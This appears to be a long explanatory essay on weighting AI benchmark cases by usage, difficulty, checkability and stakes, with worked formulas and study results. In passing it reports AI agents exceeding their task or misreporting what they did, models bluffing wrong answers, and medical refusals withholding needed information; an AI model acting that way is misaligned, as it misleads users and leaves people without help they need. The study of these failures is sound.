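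Computing and mathematics accounted for 34% of the conversations and 46% of the software requests. People delegate far more computing work than its share of employment would suggest, so the focus on computing that Wang and colleagues found in agent benchmarks is less of a distortion than it looked. However, the logs cover one company's users, and users of other systems may delegate different work. Even on Claude.ai, 35% of the conversations were personal and 19% were for coursework, and few agent benchmarks cover either.

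Success rates in logs also depend on what people choose to delegate. For requests from other companies' software, Claude's estimated success rate fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on those that would take five hours or more, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the rate fell more slowly, and the trend line wouldn't reach 50% until about 19 hours. Conversation probably helps, because users can correct the model as they go. But if users also avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, the success rate overstates how well it would do on the tasks they keep for themselves. Anthropic adds that a better model might not show a higher success rate, because people may give it harder work.

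If benchmark subjects were weighted by usage logs, as Gans proposes, the weights would describe what people gave to an existing model and might be wrong for its successor. They would also need frequent updates, because usage can change within months. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which the user gave Claude a task to complete with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November.

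Work with Anthropic's coding agent changed even faster. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In that time, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. By April, a test weighted by the October figures would have given far too much weight to bug fixes.

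### Do people delegate what they can't do, what they trust or what bores them?

Logs record what people delegate but not why, and the reason matters when deciding how to weight cases. People who delegate mainly out of need bring cases they can't do themselves. Those who delegate mainly out of trust bring whatever they believe the system can do, and those who delegate mainly to avoid tedium bring routine work they could do themselves.

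People don't seem to delegate tasks mainly because they can't do them. Claude estimated that users could have handled 96% of requests for help with everyday personal tasks themselves, and 82% of requests for software development. Users may still have needed help in some of these cases because they lacked time. Claude judged that it had succeeded at 78% of the personal requests and 61% of the software ones. So it did worse on the kind of work users were less able to do alone, though this compares only two kinds of work and relies on Claude to grade itself.

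*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a more direct account, based on a survey of 132 staff and interviews with 53 of them. The engineers mostly delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained, low in stakes or boring. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of the work Claude helped with, and 27% of it wouldn't have been done without Claude. They kept high-level design for themselves, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

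If everyone delegated like this, the hidden failures would matter much less, because few delegated cases would be both important and hard to check. But these engineers are experts who work for an AI company. Even among them, some used Claude for unfamiliar work if it seemed simple, while others preferred familiar work because they could check the results. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unknown routes and now used for their daily commute.

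Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on a broader survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic could link to their usage. Just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of work. People who delegated whole tasks more often also believed that AI could do more of their job. They may have delegated because they trusted AI, or come to trust it after seeing the results.

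Using a system can lead people to trust it too much, because they count the errors they miss as successes. System A gets only 40% of the hard-to-check cases right. If its users accept three-quarters of its wrong answers, it will seem to be right 85% of the time, and they may reasonably give it more of the same work.

User reports suggest that serious failures are easy to miss. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 ways in which AI agents depart from what users expect, such as exceeding the task or misreporting what they did. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures, and the ones users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who hadn't, perhaps because they had learned to spot it, or because people who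 miss a failure don't know they have had one.

Users do appear to improve with practice in other ways. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*, people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate, and their choice of tasks didn't explain the difference. But early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with.

People with little knowledge of a task need help most, but they seem to get less from it. In the coding sessions, Claude rated each user's expertise in the task. A session counted as a verified success if there was firm evidence that it had succeeded, such as passing tests or the user's explicit approval. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared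 with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

These comparisons account for differences in the kind and value of the work, but they may still overstate the gap. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. It rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert. Novices may also be less likely to run the tests that count as evidence of success.

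Whether System A or System B is the better choice could depend on why people delegate. If they mostly hand over tedious routine work, the share of hard-to-check cases could easily stay below the 6.6% at which B overtakes A, and the system with the higher ordinary headline score would be the right choice. If they mostly hand over what they can't do themselves, that share could be far higher, which would make B better. If they hand over the cases they trust a system to handle, each system's score needs its own weights, which have to include the cases people wrongly believe it can handle.

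Usage logs aren't enough to set the weights for cases of need, because they leave out everything people decided not to delegate. A parent who doesn't trust an AI system with the medicine leaflet never appears in them, and a novice who gives up after a few bad sessions appears only briefly. A benchmark weighted by the logs would give these people's cases little or no weight, so making the system reliable enough for them would barely raise its score.

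## Should harder questions count for more?

Weighting questions by difficulty requires no data on users, unlike weighting them by use. Test builders need only a record of which systems answered each question correctly, so some researchers have proposed scores that give harder questions more credit.

One reasonable complaint about the plain average is that easy questions can dominate it. In *EIP*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined six well-known benchmarks, for a total of 35,550 questions. Just over half came from three benchmarks that turned out to be mostly easy.

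If the questions that are hard for AI systems are also the cases people most need to delegate, giving those questions more weight would bring the score closer to what users experience. Whether the two overlap depends on what makes a question hard, and for whom.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

The share of systems that fail a question is a rough measure of its difficulty, but it depends on which systems were tested. If half of a group of weak systems fail one question and half of a group of strong systems fail another, the second question is probably harder. Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, accounts for this by estimating question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

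Its one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, places both on a single scale. The probability that a system with ability $\theta$ solves a question of difficulty $\beta$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

A system has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the system's ability. The chance rises to 73% if the question is one point easier and to 88% if it is two points easier. A computer program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded right and wrong answers.

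The two-parameter version adds the question's discrimination $a$, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

The table shows three invented questions, with the chances of a system whose ability is 1.

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance, one-parameter version | Chance, two-parameter version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
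| 1 | −1 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 38% |

When every system answers every question, the one-parameter version's ratings depend only on the number of right answers. A system that solves questions 1 and 3 gets the same rating, 1.24, as one that solves questions 1 and 2, even though question 3 is the hardest.

The two-parameter version rates the first system at −0.30 and the second at 1.36, because it weights each right answer by the question's discrimination. Solving question 3 is poor evidence of ability. A weak system, with an ability of −1, would solve it 18% of the time but would solve question 2, the easier one, only 12% of the time. (Three questions are far too few for a real estimate, but the same rule applies to long tests.)

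Item response theory estimates difficulty without giving harder questions extra weight. A tester who wants them to count for more has to add weights separately.

Researchers mostly use the theory for other purposes. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it to cut the cost of safety tests by choosing informative questions for each model. It also notes that discrimination varies widely across safety benchmarks, so a two-parameter rating could depend heavily on a few of them. *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) says researchers have made little use of the theory on language models partly because it assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution.

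The theory also treats test-takers as separate individuals, but many language models are variants of one another and share their mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for faulty answer keys, reduced this problem by choosing 114 models, no two of which had closely matching patterns of right and wrong answers.

### Several abilities in one test

A single ability rating works badly when a test mixes different skills. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, uses a version of item response theory with several abilities. In the usual form of such models, each question has a separate discrimination $a_k$ for each ability $\theta_k$, and an overall difficulty $d$:

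$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_k a_k\theta_k - d\right)}}.$$

If a question's discrimination for some ability is near zero, that ability makes almost no difference to whether a system solves it.

Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, without specifying what any benchmark was supposed to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two emerged when they repeated the analysis from scratch. This is roughly the result one would hope for, since six of the benchmarks were meant to measure reasoning and ten to measure safety.

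BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. Testers usually count it as a safety benchmark, but scores on it followed reasoning much more closely than safety. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model can get it wrong by losing track of who did what, as well as by relying on a stereotype.

WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model scores well by refusing or failing to supply it. Models with better general reasoning scored lower. Weighting WMDP by difficulty would be a mistake, because the "hard" questions are the ones where most models give the dangerous answer, and a model could get extra credit on them by knowing very little.

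BenchMIRT can show that one headline score mixes several abilities, but it can find an ability only if models differ in it. If all 100 models were equally bad at noticing missing clauses in leases, BenchMIRT would not find a "lease" ability, however many tenants needed models to do this.

### Credit for solving what others fail

Zhang and colleagues' method, Empirical Interaction Propagation (EIP, also listed as RankLLM), builds the bonus for hard questions into the score. It adapts PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. EIP bases a model's credit on which questions it solves and a question's difficulty on which models fail it.

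The calculation begins by dropping any question that every model solved or every model failed (about 2% of the total in this case). It then repeats two steps:

1. Each model divides its credit equally among the questions it failed. The total that a question receives is its new difficulty.
2. Each question divides its difficulty equally among the models that solved it. The total that a model receives is its new credit.

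If $\pi_m$ is the credit of model $m$, $F(m)$ the number of questions it failed, $\pi_q$ the difficulty of question $q$ and $S(q)$ the number of models that solved it, the two steps are

$$\pi_q \propto \sum_{m\ \text{failed}\ q} \frac{\pi_m}{F(m)}, \qquad \pi_m \propto \sum_{q\ \text{solved by}\ m} \frac{\pi_q}{S(q)}.$$

In each round, a fixed fraction of the total is split equally among everyone, which guarantees that the numbers converge from any starting values. This took about nine rounds and 0.006 seconds with Zhang and colleagues' data, while fitting the one-parameter version of item response theory took half an hour.

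An invented example with three models and three questions illustrates the method. It sets the fraction passed on according to results to 0.85, the usual value for PageRank.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Accuracy | Final credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | Right | Wrong | Right | 67% | 0.46 |
| Model Y | Right | Right | Wrong | 67% | 0.30 |
| Model Z | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 33% | 0.24 |
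| Final difficulty | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.41 | | |

X and Y have the same accuracy, but X gets 1.5 times as much credit as Y because no other model solved question 3. Solving a hard question earns a model more credit because the question carries more credit in total and fewer models share it.

After the first round, question 3 is rated the hardest because two models failed it. But X then has more than half the credit, and it failed only question 2, so question 2 becomes the hardest even though two of the three models solved it. With 35,550 questions, no single failure matters this much, but a question's difficulty still rises more when a strong model fails it than when a weak one does. If the strong model failed because the answer key was wrong, the method would rate the faulty question as especially hard.

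Zhang and colleagues applied EIP to 30 models. Its ranking mostly matched the ranking by plain accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of 0.85. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Thirty models make 435 pairs, so a tau of 0.85 means about 33 pairs, or one in 13, were in the opposite order. Most of these pairs were models with similar accuracy.

In one much larger swap, Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite even though it answered 20.2% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite answered 30.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the hard questions, of which Qwen2-0.5B solved 5.5% and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite 2.4%.

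A user would gain nothing from this reversal. Both models fail more than 94% of the hard questions, so neither should be trusted with them. On the rest, DeepSeek-Chat-Lite is clearly better. Qwen2-0.5B's lead may not reflect greater ability, because about a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, on which blind guessing gets about 10% right. A model that picks almost at random will get more of the hardest questions right than one that reliably chooses a tempting wrong answer. EIP doesn't allow for guessing, though a three-parameter version of item response theory does.

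Zhang and colleagues also tested EIP on five made-up models, so that they could decide the right ranking in advance. Two of the models each solved 61 of the 100 questions. One solved 46 easy questions and 15 of medium difficulty, and the other solved 47 easy and 14 medium. The researchers defined the first as better, and EIP ranked it higher, by 59.9 to 58.2. Plain accuracy and the one-parameter version of item response theory both scored the two models as equal. The test shows that EIP rewards harder questions, but not why a ranking should do so. Someone who delegates easy work and doesn't check it would prefer the second model.

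### Hard for models, hard for people and hard to check

Difficulty weights can represent need only if the questions that models fail are also the ones people struggle with. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found little sign of this. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets by applying one-parameter item response theory to published results from more than 4,000 language models for each dataset. The estimates also worked for newer models outside the sample, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

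They then compared these estimates with signs of difficulty for people, such as the school grade a question was meant for, experts' ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer. Most correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on competition mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, however, longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28). The correlation between the number of reasoning steps and model difficulty was 0.49 on grade-school word problems and −0.08 on the competition problems.

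These signs only approximate human difficulty. A question with a long answer can be easy, and a school grade mostly reflects when schools teach a subject. The experts' ratings are a closer measure, and they had a weak positive correlation with model difficulty on the one dataset that included them.

Zhang and colleagues report much better agreement. They showed 20 people 70 pairs of questions, each pair from a single subject, and asked which question was harder. EIP's difficulties agreed with the majority on 90% of the pairs, but less often with individuals. Of the ten people whose results the paper lists, nine agreed with EIP on 57% to 74% of the pairs and one on 37%. People evidently differ a lot in what they find hard, so a weight based on the majority's view may not suit a particular user.

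Counting how many models failed each question matched the majority on 62.9% of the pairs, while the one-parameter version of item response theory matched it on only 50.0%. The two methods should rank the questions in the same order, apart from ties, when every model has answered every question. The researchers may therefore not have fitted the alternatives well, which makes EIP's advantage over them less convincing.

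The choice of models mattered even more. The 90% figure came from a mixture of small, medium and large models. Groups of similarly sized models agreed with the majority on only 38.6% to 64.3% of the pairs. On 58% of the questions, every large model was correct, so a ranking based on the large models alone would give those questions no weight.

Together, these results suggest that questions harder for people also tend to be harder for models when difficulty varies widely, but that the link is too weak to rank the questions within one benchmark. This would also fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that models made more errors on questions people expected to be harder, since the addition problems in that study ranged from one digit to a hundred digits.

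How hard questions are for models also changes quickly. People initially beat every language model tested on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Its website now lists an average of 83.7% for nine people and 81.9% for Claude Fable, and its makers have crossed out the claim that people do better than all tested models. The questions are still as hard for people, but weights based on how often models fail would have fallen sharply.

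Even a perfect measure of human difficulty wouldn't measure checkability. The invented comparison of Systems A and B shows how difficulty weighting can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose each case's weight is the two systems' average failure rate on its subset, which is 3.5% for routine cases, 11% for moderate ones and 40% for hard-to-check ones. The hard-to-check cases then account for 31% of the total weight instead of 5%. System A scores 78.0% and System B 88.6%, so B wins, as it did when the weights were the shares of delegated cases.

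Suppose the 50 hard-to-check cases were long anagrams instead, which are easy to check, with the same numbers of right and wrong answers. The weighted scores would be the same, but users would spot nearly all of System A's mistakes and lose little from them.

The weights can also shrink when users still need them. If later systems got 98% of the hard-to-check cases right on average, each of those cases would count for less than a routine case does now, even though users would be no better at noticing the remaining errors.

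### Failures on easy questions

Giving hard questions extra weight also makes failures on easy ones look less serious. That is a problem if people assume, as the user in the calculus example did, that a system that can do difficult work can also do simple work, and so check the simple work less carefully.

Measuring how well systems do on easy work requires more than a single attempt at each question. Two measures with confusingly similar names summarise repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ are. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability $p$,

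$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Two hypothetical systems could both average 97% on a test. One has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, while the other always solves the same 97% of the questions and never solves the rest.

| | Single attempt (pass@1) | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors fall at random | 97% | More than 99.99% | 88.5% |
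| Errors always fall on the same questions | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Someone who can recognise a right answer should prefer the first system, because they can try again when it fails. Someone who asks a single question and can't check the answer has the same 97% chance of a right answer with either. People who decide from experience what to delegate can learn to avoid the kinds of task the second system fails, because it will fail them again. With the first system, they may see a task done correctly four times, stop checking and miss an error the fifth time.

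Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this problem and released it on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 short questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers in a row (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

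The five best of the 18 models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they passed only 85.8% of the families on average. They all scored 100% on the family version of pass@4, so they had the necessary abilities but didn't use them consistently. The weakest model passed 18.6% of the families.

Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families and wasn't among the top five, although it did far better than earlier models on the Remote Labor Index. A model can evidently succeed on demanding freelance projects without being consistent on simple questions.

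The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single attempts right and passed 92.4% of the families. Its errors were concentrated in a few families, where it must have been wrong roughly three times in ten. If the errors had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families.

However, the benchmark doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had already failed. They put each original question four times to each of five models from earlier in 2026 and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. They also wanted failures that would seem absurd to people. A random sample of easy questions would almost certainly produce higher scores. The gap between the scores for single attempts and for whole families is more informative than either score, though the selection probably widens that gap too.

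People aren't perfectly consistent on these questions either. Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. If their errors were random, a person would get all four variants right about 68% of the time.

Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. A wrong answer was therefore at least about twice as likely on a question with an image as on one without. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text questions.

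Sighted people can count the mugs on a table at a glance and have little reason to delegate the task. A blind person who asks how many mugs there are may need the answer and have no way to check it. An office that uses a model to count stock in thousands of photographs could check any photograph but will probably check very few.

Other evidence suggests that models are inconsistent even on questions that weren't chosen because models fail them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow simple instructions such as a word limit. It expanded each of the 541 cases into a set of ten similar prompts by rewording the request, adding a harmless extra instruction or changing a detail. The paper's measure, reliable@10, counts a case as solved only if the model passes all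 ten prompts, whereas pass^k repeats the identical prompt.

GPT-5 got 95.9% of the original cases right, but its reliable@10 was about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. It was still the most reliable of the 46 models. Gemma-3-27B rose from 17th on accuracy to 7th on reliable@10. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made the model fail many cases. All these models are at least a year old, and some of the new prompts may have been harder than the originals, but Dong and colleagues didn't select cases based on whether models had failed them.

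An earlier study, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), found that models still failed on benchmarks that developers had largely stopped using. In the typical life cycle it describes, models score below 50% when a benchmark comes out and improve until they reach about 90% to 95%. Developers then blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and switch to a harder benchmark. Retiring a benchmark this way is an extreme form of difficulty weighting because it gives easy questions a weight of zero.

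Vendrow and colleagues took questions from 15 such benchmarks, corrected or removed the faulty ones, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%. Faulty questions explained more than half of the failures on most of the benchmarks. But on most of the cleaned ones, no leading model of January 2025 answered every question correctly. In one question, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered incorrectly when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

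Some of the failures followed a pattern. On certain questions that asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Error audits found the same kind of hidden subset in chest X-rays. Nobody would have looked for this one in a test they had dismissed as solved. Current models may well have overcome these particular failures, but the incentive to ignore easy questions remains.

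Developers who train a model to earn a bonus on hard questions can't assume it will also improve on easy ones. Kordi and colleagues trained seven language models on questions from one narrow band of difficulty at a time. The models improved most on questions of similar difficulty, and less as the difference in difficulty grew. Training on hard questions sometimes made a model worse at easy ones than it was before. The largest model they tried had only 14 billion parameters, and developers normally train on a mixture of difficulties, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

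### Which users does difficulty weighting suit?

A difficulty-weighted ranking is useful to someone who delegates work near the limit of what systems can do and can check the results easily. A mathematician who can verify proofs by computer loses little when a system fails, and mainly wants to know which system will solve problems that the others can't. Difficulty weights also help researchers distinguish between leading systems on a test where nearly all of them solve the easy questions.

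Weighting questions by difficulty would not help the parent with the foreign medicine leaflet. Translating the leaflet and finding the dose is probably routine for a current system, so a difficulty-weighted score would give the case almost no weight. The usual average score would at least count it the same as any other question.

Difficulty estimates are still useful to these people if testers use them to look for unexpected failures. *Using Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) detects changes in models' behaviour with person-fit statistics, which measure how far a system's pattern of right and wrong answers departs from what its ability would predict. Suppose a system's ability is 3 and it answers 100 questions of difficulty −1. The one-parameter formula predicts about two mistakes. If it makes ten, its accuracy on them is still 90%, but it is failing five times as often as expected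 on work its users have good reason to think it can do.

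## How can need, checkability and stakes be turned into weights?

Difficulty weights don't reflect what an answer is worth to the person who needs it. A weight that does has to start from what that person could gain or lose by delegating. The derivation below is an illustration from standard decision theory. None of the benchmarks discussed after it uses the whole formula, but most use part of it.

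### The value of delegating one case

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI system to summarise a contract from a supplier. Seven quantities determine whether this is a good idea:

- $p$, the chance that the summary is right
- $B$, the benefit if it is right
- $d$, the chance that she catches a wrong summary
- $R$, the loss if she catches it, which is mostly wasted time
- $L$, the loss if she doesn't
- $c$, the cost of checking
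- $V_0$, the value of managing without the system

Checkability corresponds to $d$ and $c$, and stakes to $L$. Need is high when $V_0$ is low. A wrong summary costs her, on average,

$$H = dR + (1-d)L,$$

so the expected value of delegating is

$$V = pB - (1-p)H - c.$$

Delegation pays when this exceeds $V_0$, which means

$$p > \frac{V_0 + c + H}{B + H}.$$

Suppose a correct summary is worth £100 to her, and a wrong one costs her £20 if she catches it and £1,000 if she doesn't. Checking a summary takes £10 worth of her time, and managing without the system is worth £0. She would catch 90% of wrong summaries for a contract in her own language, but 20% for one in a language she barely reads.

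| | Own language | Foreign language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catching a wrong summary, $d$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average loss from a wrong summary, $H$ | £118 | £804 |
| Accuracy needed before delegation pays | 59% | 90% |
| Value of one more percentage point of accuracy | £2.18 | £9.04 |

The last row gives the weights. Raising accuracy by one percentage point makes one more summary in a hundred correct, which gains $B$ and avoids $H$. Each case's weight should therefore be proportional to $B + H$, which is 218 for the first contract and 904 for the second. The second contract should get about four times the weight because it is harder to check, even though the benefit and the stakes are the same. A tester would then multiply each weight by how often that kind of case comes up, which depends on what people choose to delegate.

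A catch rate of 20% is not far-fetched, since it is about what Shaw and Nave found with reasoning puzzles.

The formula also shows when checking stops being worthwhile. A check saves $(1-p)\,d\,(L-R)$ on average, and the shopkeeper's costs £10. For the contract in her own language, she would be right to stop checking once the system is wrong less than about 1.1% of the time. For the foreign one, the threshold is about 5.1%, because her checks catch so few errors. Checkability affects the weight only while people still check. If she stops, every error goes undetected and the weight rises to $B + L$, or 1,100, for both contracts.

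### Where need comes in

Need changes how accurate a system must be before someone should use it. The value of each further point of accuracy stays the same, because $V_0$ doesn't appear in $B + H$.

| Value of managing without the system | Accuracy needed, own language | Accuracy needed, foreign language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £50 | 82% | 96% |
| £0 | 59% | 90% |
| −£50 | 36% | 85% |

People should therefore accept a less reliable system when their alternative is poor, but require a more reliable one when they can't easily check its output. Both conditions apply to the parent with the leaflet.

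Need still affects which system is better, because people can decline to delegate. If they know how accurate a system is, a case is worth the higher of $V$ and $V_0$ to them. An improvement that leaves the system below the required accuracy is worth nothing to them, because they still wouldn't use it. Above that accuracy, each point is worth $B + H$. A lower $V_0$ reduces the required accuracy, so more improvements have value.

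The invented Systems A and B show how much this matters. A is slightly better on routine and moderate cases, but it is right on only 40% of hard-to-check cases, while B is right on 80%. Suppose users catch 90% of errors on routine and moderate cases and 20% on hard-to-check ones, and the other figures are the same as the shopkeeper's. The total values below are for 1,000 cases in the test's original proportions, of which 50 are hard to check.

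| How people use the system | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They delegate everything | £56,100 | £68,300 |
| They keep the hard-to-check cases back, at no loss | £78,700 | £72,900 |
| They delegate only where it pays, and each hard-to-check case they keep back costs them £300 | £63,700 | £68,300 |

If not delegating a hard-to-check case costs nothing, a system needs 90% accuracy on those cases, and neither system reaches it. People who know this don't delegate those cases, and A is then better for them. If not delegating a case costs £300, the required accuracy falls to 57%. B reaches that and A doesn't, so B is better overall. A weighted average with fixed weights can represent only the first row, where people delegate everything.

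### Penalties for wrong answers

The best-known weighting rule in current use is a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary accuracy encourages models to bluff, since a guess may be right and "I don't know" always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction $t$ confident, and scoring it as follows:

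$$\text{right: } 1, \qquad \text{"I don't know": } 0, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering then raises a model's expected score exactly when its chance $p$ of being right exceeds $t$. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) restates the rule as points lost from a perfect score, where an abstention loses 1 and a wrong answer loses $1/(1-t)$. At a threshold of 0.9, one wrong answer loses as many points as ten abstentions.

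This is the delegation formula with $B = 1$, $c = 0$ and $V_0 = 0$, so the penalty corresponds to $H$. The shopkeeper's figures correspond to penalties of 1.18 for the contract she can check and 8.04 for the one she can't. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even if it is arbitrary.

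A penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks first. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models were told that declining to answer was better than being wrong. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. In the table below, the scores with a penalty of 8 and most of the wrong-answer percentages are calculated from the published results.

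| | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 39 | −10 | −356 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 39 | 0 | −273 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 36 | 5 | −214 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 16 | −6 | −159 |
| Always declining | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus leads with a penalty of 1 because it gave fewer wrong answers. With a penalty of 8, roughly right for a contract the shopkeeper can't check, Haiku does best of the four models despite knowing far less. It overtakes Opus once the penalty exceeds about 2. All four would do worse than a system that never answered. (The models weren't told of a penalty of 8, and might have declined more often if they had been.)

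Later models did much better, but different models still led on accuracy and hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate, 17%.

Penalties can also change which improvements developers adopt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors but lowered plain accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the penalty, the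 safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

Models don't always respond to a stated penalty. The four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found almost no such response in 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

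*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models kept giving wrong answers to hard questions even when the penalty far outweighed the possible reward. Training may fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to produce a single model that follows any stated threshold, which earlier attempts had struggled to do. In the meantime, a tester can still penalize errors heavily in the score, whether or not the model adapts to the penalty.

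A more serious limitation is that the rule gives every abstention the same value. When a system declines to answer, the user has to manage without it, so the abstention is worth $V_0$. That may be fine for a doctor with a colleague next door but terrible for a parent who has nobody to ask. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions, scores the harm from leaving out needed information on a scale from 0 to 4. A complete refusal scores 4, the worst, and directing people to help they have said they can't get scores 3. A model that declined everything would do tolerably on AA-Omniscience but terribly on this scale. The users' need determines which result a buyer should care about.

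### The worst group and the worst cases

Worst-group accuracy puts all the weight on the subset where a system is least accurate. Its advantage is that nobody has to estimate benefits or losses. Training systems to improve it can also work, as the experiments described earlier showed.

But the least accurate subset may not be where delegation does the most damage. Suppose a system summarises 70% of the own-language contracts correctly and 85% of the foreign ones. The own-language accuracy is above the 59% required, and delegating one of these contracts earns the shopkeeper about £25 on average. The foreign accuracy is below the 90% required, and delegating one of those loses her about £46 on average. A developer who worked only on the least accurate group would not reduce the losses on foreign contracts. Degenerative joint disease was a similar case in the X-ray study.

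Testers could instead target the subset with the lowest value of delegation. This requires the estimates that worst-group accuracy avoids, though rough ones would often be enough. In the shopkeeper's case, testers only need to know that she can check one kind of contract and not the other.

A related approach averages scores over only the worst individual cases, such as the worst 5%, whatever subset they belong to. Financial risk managers call this measure conditional value at risk. It needs marks that reflect how bad each answer is. If answers are marked only right or wrong, every system that gets more than 5% wrong receives the same score, because its worst 5% are all failures.

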